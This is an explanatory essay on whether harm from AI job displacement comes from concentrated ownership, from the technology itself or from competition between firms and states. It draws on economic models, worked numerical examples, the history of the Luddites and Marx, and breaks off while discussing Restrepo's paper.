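# AI Job Loss: Whether the Problem Is Who Controls the Tools, and Whether Spreading Power Would Solve It

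## The dispute and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do a growing share of paid work. If employers use it to replace workers, those workers lose income and the owners of the machines gain it. People who worry about this disagree over the cause. Some think the harm would come from a small group owning the machines and using them against everyone else. Others think that a machine that can replace human labour is dangerous whoever owns it, or that competition would push every owner towards the same harmful use. This matters because many reformers want to spread power over AI more widely, which would help a great deal if concentrated power is the cause but much less otherwise.

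*Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), by security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders, gives the example of a doctor who gets an AI assistant. The assistant might give the doctor more time to listen to patients and explain things properly. Or the managers of the practice might give that doctor five times the patients and fire the other four doctors. The software is the same either way, and Schneier and Sanders conclude that market incentives, not the technology, determine which happens.

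### Three accounts of the harm

Their conclusion is a version of the *control view*, which holds that the harm comes mainly from who owns and directs AI, so the same technology in other hands would do little harm. They borrow it from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who said on the Ezra Klein Show in 2021 that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". Chiang asked how much a new technology would frighten people if the whole world were run roughly like Denmark, with universal health care, child care and perhaps a basic income. His answer was "much, much less", though not zero.

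Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to found modern AI, took the same view in a Financial Times interview in September 2025. He predicted that rich people would use AI to replace workers, causing mass unemployment and soaring profits, and said, "That’s not AI’s fault, that is the capitalist system" (Ma, *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment*, 2025). In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) quote the remark with approval and build on it, arguing that an economy organised around endless growth makes advanced AI much more dangerous than it need be.

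The example leaves out how much more care patients would want. Hinton said in June 2025 that if AI made doctors five times as efficient, people could have five times as much health care for the same price, because patients nearly always want more. If so, a manager who cares only about profit might still keep all five doctors. "Market incentives" therefore covers at least two things, the aims of whoever runs the practice and the amount of extra care patients would use, and a change of owner alters only the aims.

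The *technology view* holds that machines able to replace human labour do harm whoever owns them, because they remove the value of work and the leverage it gives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this view. It argues that economies and states serve ordinary people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because nothing runs without them. Labour has received about 60 per cent of US output for over a century. Employers need workers, so strikes hurt them, and governments need taxpayers, so they have a reason to keep people reasonably content. Once AI does the work more cheaply, employers and governments need people less, even if nobody intends this, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens.

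Matthew Butterick, a writer, programmer and lawyer, calls AI "inherently political technology" for similar reasons. Butterick, in *Extinction-level capitalism*, expects it to corrode liberal democracy even if it works as intended and nobody misuses it. (The mechanism there is that AI amplifies the existing concentration of capital, which a defender of the control view could fairly claim as evidence for the other side.)

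The dispute over jobs concerns AI that does what its owners want. Whether a very capable AI might escape human control is a separate question. Hinton, for example, blames capitalism for unemployment and also puts the chance that superintelligent AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent.

The technology view depends on how far AI gets. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stalled while employers still needed many people, those people would keep some leverage, and the technology view would be much weaker. The control view does not depend on how far AI gets, since even fairly modest software can let a manager fire four doctors.

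According to the *competition view*, rivalry between firms and between states forces them to use AI in harmful ways, even when nobody wants this and power is widely spread. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this formally, starting from the premise that laid-off workers are also customers.

If a firm pays a worker $100 for a task that AI could do for $30, it saves $70 by replacing the worker. If the worker recovers 30 per cent of the lost wage from a new job or benefits, and used to spend half of every dollar on this industry's products, the industry loses $35 of sales. With ten equal firms sharing the market, the firm that made the layoff loses only $3.50 of those sales, and its rivals lose the rest.

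Suppose also that each further task is harder to automate than the last, at a rate *k*. If *s* is the saving per task, ℓ is the sales the industry loses per task, and *N* is the number of firms, then each firm acting alone automates a share (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k* of its tasks. Firms that could bind themselves to act together would stop at (*s* − ℓ)/*k*. With the numbers above, these shares are 66.5/*k* and 35/*k*, so firms acting alone automate nearly twice as much as their owners would jointly choose. Foresight doesn't prevent this, because automating that much is each firm's best choice whatever the others do.

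The gap widens as the number of rivals grows, and it disappears for a monopolist. This is awkward for supporters of the control view, who tend to want more competition (Schneier and Sanders ask for strong antitrust enforcement). The basic model assumes that wages never change and that owners spend none of their profits in the industry, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax both assumptions and still find a gap. They also find that giving workers shares in the firm narrows the gap without closing it, that a basic income does not change it, and that a tax on each automated task would close it. However, they measure the gap against the level of automation that maximises owners' profits, so a monopolist who reaches that level may still be treating workers badly.

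Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, extend the argument from firms to nations. They say countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job, but nuclear weapons were much harder to restrict because nothing else does what they do. They argue that full automation of work would also give countries an advantage they couldn't get any other way, so any country that refused it would fall behind. Barnett and colleagues welcome this prospect and have a stake in it, since their company, Mechanize, builds this kind of automation and they end the essay by recruiting engineers. The Cosmos Institute replies that societies have steered technology before and may manage it again. The point about substitutes seems good, but it only supports the claim that somebody will build the machines, and leaves open how a country divides what they produce.

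The same people often hold both the competition view and the technology view. Kulveit and colleagues do, and they expect those who resist replacing people to lose out to those who don't. The two views still imply different remedies. A rule that binds every firm at once could stop a race between firms, but it would not restore the bargaining power of workers whom nobody needs.

### The looms

The argument is two centuries old, and both sides can claim the Luddites, depending on the county. In 1811 textile workers in Nottinghamshire began breaking knitting frames in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) holds that the Luddites never feared machines, only their social effects and the people who set the terms of change. The documents in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* partly support this for Nottinghamshire. A magistrate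 there wrote in February 1812 that "resentment against those hosiers who paid the under-price" had been the leading feature of the attacks (hosiers were the merchants who gave out the knitting work). But the same letter records that the men also broke frames built wider to speed up the work, and a reward poster concerns frames that had been working at full price. In Yorkshire the machines themselves were the target. In March 1812 thirty or more disguised men broke into a house at Linthwaite, smashed ten pairs of shears and a brushing machine, and threatened to blow up the premises if they ever found machinery there again.

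Marx stated the control view in *Capital Volume One* when he wrote that workers needed time and experience "to distinguish between machinery and its employment by capital". He argued that machinery by itself shortens the hours of labour, but lengthens them when it serves capital. He compared economists who treated every complaint about the use of machines as a complaint against machines to a cut-throat who blames the knife and then asks whether the court means to abolish knives. But in some of the evidence in *Capital*, the effects of the machine are hard to separate from the effects of how it was used. Besides the power loom's ruin of the hand weavers, Marx cites the engineer James Nasmyth, who brought in self-acting tools after the strikes of 1851 and cut the number of adult men he employed from 1,500 to 750. Nasmyth wanted to be rid of strikers, but he also needed a machine that could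 replace them.

### Money and power in the doctors' practice

The dispute requires some economic terms, which the medical practice can illustrate. Suppose its five doctors are its only staff and earn $200,000 each, and the practice takes in $1.5 million a year.

*Displacement* is the loss of tasks or jobs because a machine now does them, as happens to the four doctors the managers fire. Economists weigh it against the creation of new tasks for people, which in the past has largely made up for the loss. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research finding that displacement has intensified over the past four decades and that new work has not always kept pace.

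The *labour share* is the part of income paid for work. Economists usually quote it for a whole country, but the practice has one too. It starts at two-thirds and falls to about 13 per cent if only one doctor remains and fees stay the same. The rest of the income goes to the owners of *capital*, which means everything productive other than human work, including buildings, machines, chips and AI software.

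Economists use *rent* to mean income above what is needed to keep a worker, firm or machine in its present use. A doctor who would stay in her job for $150,000 but earns $200,000 receives a rent of $50,000. A manager with a convincing AI substitute can cut her pay by that $50,000 without firing anyone, so a count of lost jobs can miss much of the damage.

*Market power* is a seller's ability to raise prices, or an employer's ability to hold down wages, without losing all its customers or workers. The only practice in a remote town may have both kinds, which would let it keep most of what the assistant saves. A practice with rivals nearby, all using the same assistant, would have to pass much of the saving on to patients through lower fees.

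"Control" needs more careful definition than any of these terms, because people use it for three things, and someone can have one without the others: a *say* in how AI is used, *access* to it, and *ownership*, meaning the right to its profits. Schneier and Sanders favour reforms that involve all three. They want companies to owe a duty to stakeholders beyond their majority shareholders, which would give workers a rather weak say. They praise Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions built as a public good, and the cheap models that Chinese developers give away, both of which widen access. They would also tax and redistribute profits, which would spread part of the benefit of ownership.

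Spreading one of the three can leave the other two as concentrated as before. If the practice switches to a free model, its managers can still fire four doctors, and more cheaply than before. If the doctors hold a minority of the practice's shares, they receive part of the gain from their own dismissal but cannot prevent it. An elected staff council with a veto over dismissals could block the firings, but the owners would still receive all the profit.

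### Four harms

People who argue about AI and jobs often have different losses in mind:

- lost income, when wages stop and nothing replaces them;
- lost bargaining power, when withholding work no longer costs an employer or a government anything;
- lost standing, when people lose the respect and purpose that a job gave them;
- hardship during the change, even if new jobs arrive in the end.

Chiang's imagined Denmark deals well with lost income, but it is less clear that it deals with lost standing. Hinton dismissed a universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone) because it "won't deal with human dignity". O'Neill and colleagues recall the economist John Maynard Keynes's 1930 warning that the end of scarcity would leave mankind "deprived of its traditional purpose". They also cite studies in which more automatable jobs tend to be less satisfying, so people may not much miss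 some of the work that disappears. However, those studies use data from 2013, long before AI could write a report.

Bargaining power is the hardest of the four for the control view, because it can fall while incomes rise. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world where people live well on dividends or state payments while their influence over the economy shrinks year by year. Such payments last only as long as the people who fund them choose to continue, unless the recipients have some other way to make them continue.

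The economists whom Marx attacked called hardship during the transition "a temporary inconvenience". Marx answered that the inconvenience never ends, because machinery keeps moving into new trades, and that a worker trained for one narrow task is worth little outside it. The trap that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe also does its damage during the transition, because sales fall while displaced workers are short of money, even if they eventually find new work.

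## How to separate a problem of control from a problem of technology

The control view, the technology view and the competition view are often different explanations of the same event, such as four doctors losing their jobs. Philosophers have a method for this kind of disagreement. *Collingwood and Manipulability-based Approaches to Causation* (Popa, 2016) traces it from R. G. Collingwood to James Woodward. In one of Collingwood's senses, the cause of an event is something we can bring about or prevent in order to bring about or prevent the event. In Woodward's stricter version, one thing directly causes another if some change to the first would change the second while everything else relevant stayed the same.

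For AI and jobs, two tests can help separate a problem of control from a problem of technology. The first keeps the technology the same and changes who controls it, for example by giving the same software to different owners, to see whether the harm goes away. The second keeps control the same and changes the technology, to see whether the harm appears with the new technology. On the competition view, neither the owner nor the technology is to blame, so a third test is needed that varies the number of rivals or whether a common rule binds them all.

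Schneier and Sanders make a similar distinction when they argue that society faces independent choices about technology and about its social system. But they also say that capitalism steers technology, which in turn steers markets, and this makes the test much harder to apply in practice than in theory.

### A village of 100 people

Suppose a village of 100 people produces goods worth $1,000 a day. Everyone works for the same pay, wages come to $700, and the remaining $300 is profit. Then AI raises output to $1,500 and cuts total wages to $150, which leaves $1,350 in profit.

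If ten people own everything, the other ninety live on wages alone, and their income falls from $7 a day to $1.50. Each owner's income rises from $37 to $136.50. If all 100 people own equal shares, everyone's income rises from $10 to $15.

| Daily income of an ordinary villager | Ten people own everything | Everyone owns an equal share |
|---|---|---|
| Old technology | $7 | $10 |
| AI | $1.50 | $15 |

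With AI in place, an ordinary villager makes $13.50 a day more when everyone owns everything than when ten people do. The effect of AI depends on who the owners are. It costs the villager $5.50 a day when ten people own everything and brings in an extra $5 when everyone does.

Ownership of company shares is about as concentrated as wealth in the village where ten people in a hundred are owners. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Wealth in the village has a Gini of 0.9. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) gives US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and more than 0.9 for shares in listed companies.

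When AI reaches the ten-owner village, the Gini coefficient for income rises from 0.27 to 0.81, nearly as high as the one for wealth, because almost all income now comes from capital. Growiec and colleagues derive the extreme case, in which machines can do every essential task, so the labour share tends towards zero and income becomes as unequal as capital ownership. If everyone owned the same amount of capital, everyone would end up with the same income.

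So ownership decides whether the villagers become poorer. It doesn't stop their wages from falling from $7 to $1.50, which happens in both columns, or preserve their power to strike. If pay roughly matches what each person adds, a villager who stays home now costs the village about $1.50 a day, down from $7. The equal village could pay out its profits as wages, giving everyone $15 for turning up, but a villager who refused to turn up would still cost the others only $1.50.

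A defender of the control view can reply that people who each own a hundredth of everything hardly need to strike, since they have no separate employer to strike against. That seems right as long as they keep their shares. The defender could also object that the example assumes its conclusion by supposing that AI cuts wages equally whoever is in charge. A self-governing village might choose machines that made its people's work more valuable. Whether such machines are available depends partly on how easily capital can replace labour, which the example takes as given.

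### Why "mainly" has no single answer

On the control view, the harm comes mainly from who owns and directs AI. In the ten-owner village, ninety people each lose $5.50 a day. They would have lost nothing if the village had kept its old technology or if everyone had owned an equal share. The new technology and the unequal ownership therefore each account for the whole loss, so this comparison can't show which is the main cause.

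Epidemiologists often meet this problem. Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, discusses phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that causes intellectual disability in people who have a faulty gene and eat food containing phenylalanine. Removing either the gene or the phenylalanine prevents the disability, so the condition is 100 per cent genetic and 100 per cent environmental. Krieger complains that public health bodies still publish tables in which the causes of ill health add up to 100 per cent.

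In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, the geneticist Lewontin (2006, first published in 1974) explains when it does make sense to divide a result among its causes. If two men lay bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting the bricks each one laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick would be absurd.

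How the blame in the village divides between control and technology depends on which change is assumed to come first. An ordinary person gets $10 in the village with neither AI nor concentrated ownership, and $1.50 in the village with AI and ten owners, a difference of $8.50. If ownership became concentrated first, that cost the person $3 and AI then cost another $5.50, so technology accounts for about two-thirds of the loss. If AI came first, it added $5 and concentrated ownership then took away $13.50, so control accounts for more than the entire loss.

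*Causal Attribution Bounds* (Weitze, 2025) shows that this is a general problem. Each cause has some effect by itself, the rest is a joint effect, and no rule determines how to divide the joint part. Weitze proposes reporting the whole range of defensible answers. In the village, control accounts for $3 to $13.50 of the loss, and technology for anything from a $5.50 loss to a $5 gain. Ownership makes no difference to the $5.50 fall in wages, so AI accounts for all of it and the range is a single figure.

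Weitze adds that people can be unsure how to divide the blame and still be sure what to do. Lewontin similarly argues that even if genes account for all the variation in a trait, a simple change in the environment may still transform it. For AI and jobs, it is useful to ask which cause people can change, what they would have to give up to change it, and how long the change would last.

Keeping AI out of the village would preserve everyone's wages and their power to strike, but it would cost $500 a day in lost output. The ten owners could instead keep the machines and hand over about 41 per cent of the profits for everyone to share equally. The other ninety would then be back to $7 a day, and each owner would still receive $87, more than twice the old $37. Sharing is a much cheaper remedy for lost income, but it is harder to say which remedy would last longer. A neighbouring village might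 use AI to undercut this one's prices and so end the ban, while the owners might tire of sharing and stop, since the ninety could no longer do much damage by striking.

### What each view predicts

The village example uses invented numbers and only two settings for each cause. Real firms and countries offer more cases for testing the three views, which lead to different predictions about them.

| Case | Control view | Technology view | Competition view |
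|---|---|---|---|
| The same machine under different institutions | Harm varies widely and is small where workers have a say | Harm varies at first, then converges as employers need fewer people | Harm varies only where firms are sheltered from rivals or one rule binds them all |
| Worker-owned firms | Few layoffs, and members share the gains | Members receive profits, but their work loses value as fast as anyone's | They automate nearly as much as rivals, or lose business to them |
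| Countries with equal wealth | AI raises most people's incomes | Incomes may rise, but wages and bargaining power fall as they do elsewhere | They automate as fast as other countries, or fall behind |
| Markets with many AI suppliers | Less harm, because no supplier can dictate terms | As much harm or more, because cheaper AI undercuts wages sooner | More automation, because every rival can afford it |
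| Wages under full automation | Wages may collapse, but only people without capital become poorer | Wages stop being a source of income or leverage, whoever owns the machines | Firms replace everyone, even if every firm loses by it |

The row on AI suppliers needs care because Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count the firms that use AI, not the firms that sell it. A single supplier could serve thousands of employers that compete fiercely with each other. Breaking up that supplier would weaken its hold over them but would not slow their race to automate, and could speed it up by making AI cheaper.

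The prediction that firms might replace everyone at a loss comes from an extreme case of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, in which every task is equally easy to automate. If AI saves the ten firms only $30 a task instead of $70, the saving is less than the $35 of sales the industry loses with each layoff, but more than the $3.50 that falls on the firm responsible. All ten therefore automate, and each ends up $5 worse off per task than if none had. A firm that held back alone would still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs and save nothing.

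The control view would be weaker if income losses were as large as elsewhere in places where people widely owned AI and had a real say in its use. A version of the view that includes bargaining power would also fail if workers with strong legal rights lost their influence as the machines improved.

The technology view would be hard to defend if wages and strikes still gave workers power after AI could do nearly all work more cheaply than people. Lasting differences in how workers fare at workplaces with the same machines would also weaken it. German plants provide a little evidence of such differences. Robots made existing production workers there more likely to keep their jobs, but only in plants with a works council, a body that employees elect to represent them. This evidence is limited because those plants still needed many workers.

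The best evidence against the competition view would be close rivals who held back from automation for years without a binding rule, or crowded industries that automated no more than monopolies did. It would also matter if laid-off workers moved into better-paid jobs, because in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model they would then spend more than before, each firm would capture only part of the extra sales, and competition would make firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that this describes most economies, because workers displaced in the past have suffered large, lasting drops in earnings.

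*Corporate governance, ownership, and the introduction of new technology* compares US manufacturers that have employee share-ownership plans with conventional firms of similar size in the same industries and areas. The employee-owned plants were significantly more likely to use robots and AI. This counts against the idea that workers would reject the machines if they owned the firm, but the finding fits both the control view and the competition view. Employees may welcome automation when they share the returns, or the plants may have had to automate to keep up with competitors. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know what happened to jobs after the machines arrived.

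Pérotin, an economist at the University of Leeds, and co-authors come closer to measuring job security. They found that when demand changed by the same amount, French worker cooperatives adjusted pay more and employment less than conventional firms did. This favours the control view, although the steadier employment mainly benefited men and people in low-skill jobs. A fall in demand is also a milder test of job security than a machine that can permanently replace the worker.

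Benveniste (2026), in *Buying Out the Means of Production*, studied Italian firms that were bought by their workers. Base wages fell by 9 per cent, but total pay, including the workers' share of profits, did not fall. Benveniste found no sign of lower productivity or investment. Less of the workers' income came from wages and more from ownership, which moved them a short way towards the position of the villagers with equal shares. But the buyout caused this change, so the study offers little evidence about how a worker-owned firm would cope with AI.

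### How these tests go wrong

The same features of a firm can influence both the institutions and the machines it chooses. In Germany, works councils cover 9 per cent of employees in plants with 5 to 50 workers and 89 per cent in plants with more than 500, according to figures cited in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025). A simple comparison of plants with and without councils would therefore largely compare big plants with small ones.

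Findeisen and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing each worker with a similar worker in a plant with the same council status. But they also find that plants with councils buy higher-quality robots, so the technology changes along with the institution. The Chinese and Swiss models that Schneier and Sanders praise raise the same difficulty. If different systems build different machines, that supports the claim that institutions matter, but it doesn't show what the same machine would do under different control.

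Benveniste compares the worker buyouts with similar firms that were also restructuring but kept conventional owners, which is a better comparison than most. However, workers presumably prefer to buy firms they expect to survive.

A cause that is present everywhere is particularly easy to miss. Krieger quotes the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, who observed that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. If capital is highly concentrated in every country in a study, differences in technology may appear to explain all the differences in harm, and ownership may appear to explain none. A study of firms that all use the same AI model would have the opposite bias. Lewontin's warning applies to both, since an analysis of this sort describes only the range of conditions in its sample. The remedy would be to find countries where ordinary people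 own a large part of the capital, and these are scarce. (Denmark, as Chiang imagines it, is a test of public services and perhaps a basic income, which is a different thing.)

Timing also makes the two problems hard to separate. Growiec and colleagues compare a future in which machines do some essential tasks with one in which they do all of them. Inequality rises at first in both. If some tasks still need people, workers move into them, their labour becomes scarce and well paid, and inequality eventually falls back towards its earlier level. If no task needs people, labour's share of income keeps falling. The early years of these two futures could look much the same, so a decade of rising inequality would not prove the technology view right. A decade of well-protected jobs would not prove it wrong either, if employers still needed the people in them.

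People can also state any of the three views in a way that nothing could refute. If Danish workers lost out to AI, a defender of the control view could say that Denmark is still capitalist. If wages held up, a defender of the technology view could say that AI was not yet good enough, no matter how good it had become. If a firm kept its staff, a defender of the competition view could say that its rivals weren't putting enough pressure on it. Each of these replies might be true in a particular case. To make the views testable, their defenders would have to say beforehand how widely power must be spread, what share of work AI must be able to do, or how many rivals count as competition, and which of the four harms should then appear.

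## What happens to wages when machines can replace labour, whoever owns them

The village example assumed that AI would cut wages. Economists disagree about whether it would, and the answer depends mostly on how much work still needs people and how fast the stock of machines grows. In most of their models, who owns the machines hardly affects wages, so these models are a good test of the technology view.

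### From jobs to tasks

Few machines do a whole job, so economists usually study automation task by task. A doctor, for example, examines patients, writes notes and explains results, and AI may take over the notes years before it can do the examinations.

Automating a task pushes wages in two directions. The *displacement effect* lowers them, because people who used to do that task now compete for the tasks that remain. The *productivity effect* raises them, because if the machine cuts costs, prices tend to fall and customers spend some of what they save on things that people still make.

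New tasks can also appear, and in the past they have created a lot of work. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, doubt that this would continue indefinitely. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task a person can.) They divide work into small pieces, such as recalling a theory or judging from a student's face whether the lesson is going well. A seemingly new task such as prompt engineering consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the result and judging it, all of which people did long before chatbots. New jobs therefore help workers only while machines cannot do some of the pieces.

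### Hammers and hands

The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures how readily firms swap workers for machines. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 5 per cent more machines per worker, σ is 0.5. Economists call machines and workers gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1.

A standard formula shows why this matters. Suppose an economy has *K* units of capital and *L* units of labour, and its daily output in dollars is

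*Y* = 100 × [½*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

With one unit each of labour and capital, output is $100 whatever σ is. If markets are competitive, workers and owners get $50 each. Capital then increases while labour stays at one unit. When σ is 0.5, the formula reduces to 200*KL*/(*K* + *L*), so four units of capital produce $160. The table shows how income is divided for three values of σ.

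| σ | Wages with 4 units of capital | Capital income with 4 units | Wages with 100 units | Capital income with 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (gross complements) | $128 | $32 | $196 | $2 |
| 2 (gross substitutes) | $75 | $150 | $275 | $2,750 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | $50 | $200 | $50 | $5,000 |

In the first row, owners accumulate a hundred times as much capital but end up with less income than they started with, and nearly all income goes to workers. In the second row, labour's share falls to 9 per cent, but wages still rise more than fivefold. Pay can therefore rise even when labour's share of income falls.

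In this formula, adding machines of the same kind never lowers wages, so wages don't fall within any row. They fall when the kind of machine changes. If an economy with four units of capital moved from the first row to the last, output would rise from $160 to $250, but wages would drop from $128 to $50.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel argued that capital has so far complemented labour. Hammers lose value when there are too few hands to use them, and hands gain value when hammers are plentiful, so when rich people invested, they pushed down the return on capital and pushed up other people's wages. The economist Thomas Piketty had argued in 2013 that capital has long been a gross substitute for labour, so that accumulation by the rich makes inequality steadily worse. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but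 will probably be right about the future, as AI allows capital to replace labour.

They have good evidence about the past. They cite a 2019 review by Knoblach and colleagues of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which supports a low elasticity for the US economy. Capital's share of income in rich countries has also mostly stayed between 20 and 40 per cent, even though the amount of capital has grown enormously. Inventors have mainly tried to save labour, whereas if robots could already replace workers, a firm with 100 workers and 1,000 equivalent robots would gain ten times as much from improving the robots by 1 per cent as from improving the workers by the same amount.

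However, these estimates come from machines that needed people to run them. *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026) has a newer estimate for AI itself. It treats AI hardware as a separate kind of capital in a model of the US economy and puts the elasticity between AI and the combination of skilled workers and equipment at about 0.89, which makes them complements, though only just. The data on AI capital end in 2024, when it was still a tiny part of the capital stock, so the estimate is weak evidence about AI agents that can do a day's work alone.

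### When income follows wealth

Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that machines can make every good or service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. Extra robots then no longer need extra workers to be productive, so their owners' share of income rises towards 100 per cent. Trammell and Patel allow that wages might still be very high in absolute terms.

Under full automation, income would become about as unequal as wealth, as it nearly did in the ten-owner village. Trammell and Patel, whose US Gini coefficients Growiec and colleagues use, calculate that the coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75 if everyone held the same mix of assets. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

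Trammell and Patel expect the real outcome to be more unequal than that, because people hold different assets. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property, and a modest house doesn't help produce or run AI. The richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of listed shares, and the bottom half own 1 per cent. The Gini coefficient for listed shares is 0.9, which is probably too low because it is calculated as if everyone within each of four wealth groups owned the same amount. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

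"Capital" covers both AI software and the machines it runs on, and Growiec and colleagues show that their owners may fare very differently. In their model, production needs physical capital and instructions, and the instructions can come from people or from AI software:

output = *F*(physical capital, *G*(human thinking, AI software)).

Physical capital and instructions are gross complements. A robot without instructions stands idle, and instructions without a robot or a chip accomplish nothing. The model then has three stages:

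- AI is a tool that people use. Software becomes plentiful while people remain scarce, so software's share of income eventually shrinks towards zero and labour keeps a stable share.
- AI does some essential tasks alone. Software's share may stay high for longer, but it still dwindles in the end, because the other tasks need people.
- AI does all essential tasks. Instructions are no longer scarce, whoever or whatever supplies them, and the share going to physical capital tends to 100 per cent.

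So in the last stage, income goes to the owners of compute and robots, and the shares going to workers and AI software both tend to zero. Software owners might do extremely well until hardware becomes the bottleneck. This result assumes that income roughly follows what each input contributes. Growiec and colleagues leave monopoly power out of the model, and a company that could stop others from copying its software might keep charging a high price for it.

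### The argument that wages must rise

*Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2017) reaches a much more hopeful result. It assumes perfect competition, a constant interest rate, and production in which doubling every input doubles the output, and it compares economies with better and worse technology in steady state. Under these assumptions, better technology always raises the real wage of at least one type of worker. It also raises the average wage, as long as machines and other investment goods don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. If people can move freely between occupations, every type of worker gains.

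The reasoning is short when the economy makes a single good. Leaving out materials, total wages equal output minus the cost of capital:

*wL* = *F* − (*r* + δ)*K*,

where *r* is the interest rate and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Better technology raises output. Owners can't claim the gain on their existing machines, because competition between savers holds the return at *r*. Any new machine earns only what it adds. The gain therefore goes to labour, the one input whose supply cannot expand.

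Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019) points out that Herbert Simon, who had been wondering what happened to the horses, made the core of this argument in a 1965 book.

To put numbers on Simon's version, suppose a dollar of output takes half an hour of work and uses up 25 cents of capital. At 10 per cent interest, the capital costs 27.5 cents, which leaves 72.5 cents for the half-hour, a wage of $1.45 an hour. If a new machine halves the work and doubles the capital, the capital costs 55 cents, which leaves 45 cents for a quarter of an hour. The wage rises to $1.80 an hour, even though each dollar of output now takes half as much work.

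But workers gain only if capital stays cheap. If a rush to buy machines drove the interest rate above 27.5 per cent, the wage would fall below $1.45. The economist Ben Moll made the general point in a comment under the Digitopoly post that the result fails if the supply of capital is less than perfectly elastic. Caselli and Manning see no obvious reason for new technology to raise interest rates. They note, though, that in most standard models the rate depends partly on growth, and that their steady states have none. An AI boom would presumably bring a lot of growth, which could raise the rate.

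Their condition on prices looks more likely to hold. Luduvice and Pinheiro find that the quality-adjusted price of AI hardware fell by 97 per cent between 2013 and 2024, or about 27 per cent a year. The assumption of perfect competition is more doubtful, since wages could fall if technology let firms raise prices further above costs. The gains could also go to the owners of another scarce input, such as mines for a rare mineral that robots needed.

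The technology view depends most on the assumption that labour remains scarce. Caselli and Manning discuss what would happen if firms could build robots identical to people. Labour would no longer be in fixed supply, and in the steady state wages and all prices would fall to zero. They describe this as total abundance and say that studying the transition to it would take a different model. Their theorem is good evidence that ordinary labour-saving machines need not impoverish workers, but it does not cover machines that can do everything.

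### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh's model covers both cases. Tasks differ in complexity, and machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. The tasks themselves are gross complements, so the economy needs all of them. If the elasticity between tasks is 0.5 and machines can do a share Φ of them, then as long as labour is scarce, output is

*Y* = *A* / [Φ²/*K* + (1 − Φ)²/*L*],

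where *A* is the general level of productivity. Take *A* as 1 and suppose there are ten units of capital for each worker. With no automation the wage is 1. It rises to 3.3 when machines can do half the tasks, and peaks at about 4.7 when they can do 70 per cent. Then displacement overtakes productivity. At 90 per cent the wage has dropped to 1.2, and at 91 per cent it is back to 1.

Beyond that point, so few tasks are left for people alone that some workers must compete directly with machines, and a person's wage equals the cost of using the machine that could replace them. That point depends on the amount of capital per worker, not on the elasticity between tasks, so wages could still fall in future even if all 2,419 estimates are right about the past.

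So far we have treated the amount of capital as fixed. In reality, automation makes investment more profitable, so people build more machines, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. If investment kept up perfectly, the return on capital would stay constant, as Caselli and Manning assume, and wages would rise with every advance until machines could do the last task, then collapse. If investment lagged, wages could collapse much earlier.

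In Korinek and Suh's simulations, long-run wage growth is fastest when machines take over about 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Faster automation slows wage growth, and above 18 per cent a year wages stop growing. These figures are only illustrative, since they depend on the values chosen for how much people save and how productive capital is.

They simulate four futures:

- In business as usual, machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, and output grows by about 2 per cent a year with wages rising nearly as fast.
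- If full automation arrives in 20 years, wages rise slightly at first and collapse before the end.
- If it arrives in five years, they collapse after about three.
- If AI automates a large block of tasks quickly but a long tail remains, wages collapse and then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

In the early years of the last two futures, a worker could not easily tell whether the collapse was permanent.

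Scarce natural resources make the outlook for workers worse. Korinek and Suh add a fixed input, such as minerals, to their model and assume it receives a tenth of income. The shortage of minerals then holds back investment while automation continues, so even in the business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about 10 years and labour is no longer scarce after 25.

### Could workers earn more after AGI than before?

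*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) seems to contradict Korinek and Suh. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that computers can eventually do all valuable work with a finite amount of compute. As compute grows, machines take over all the "bottleneck" work that growth depends on, such as producing energy or food. People may keep some "supplementary" work, perhaps in hospitality or the arts.

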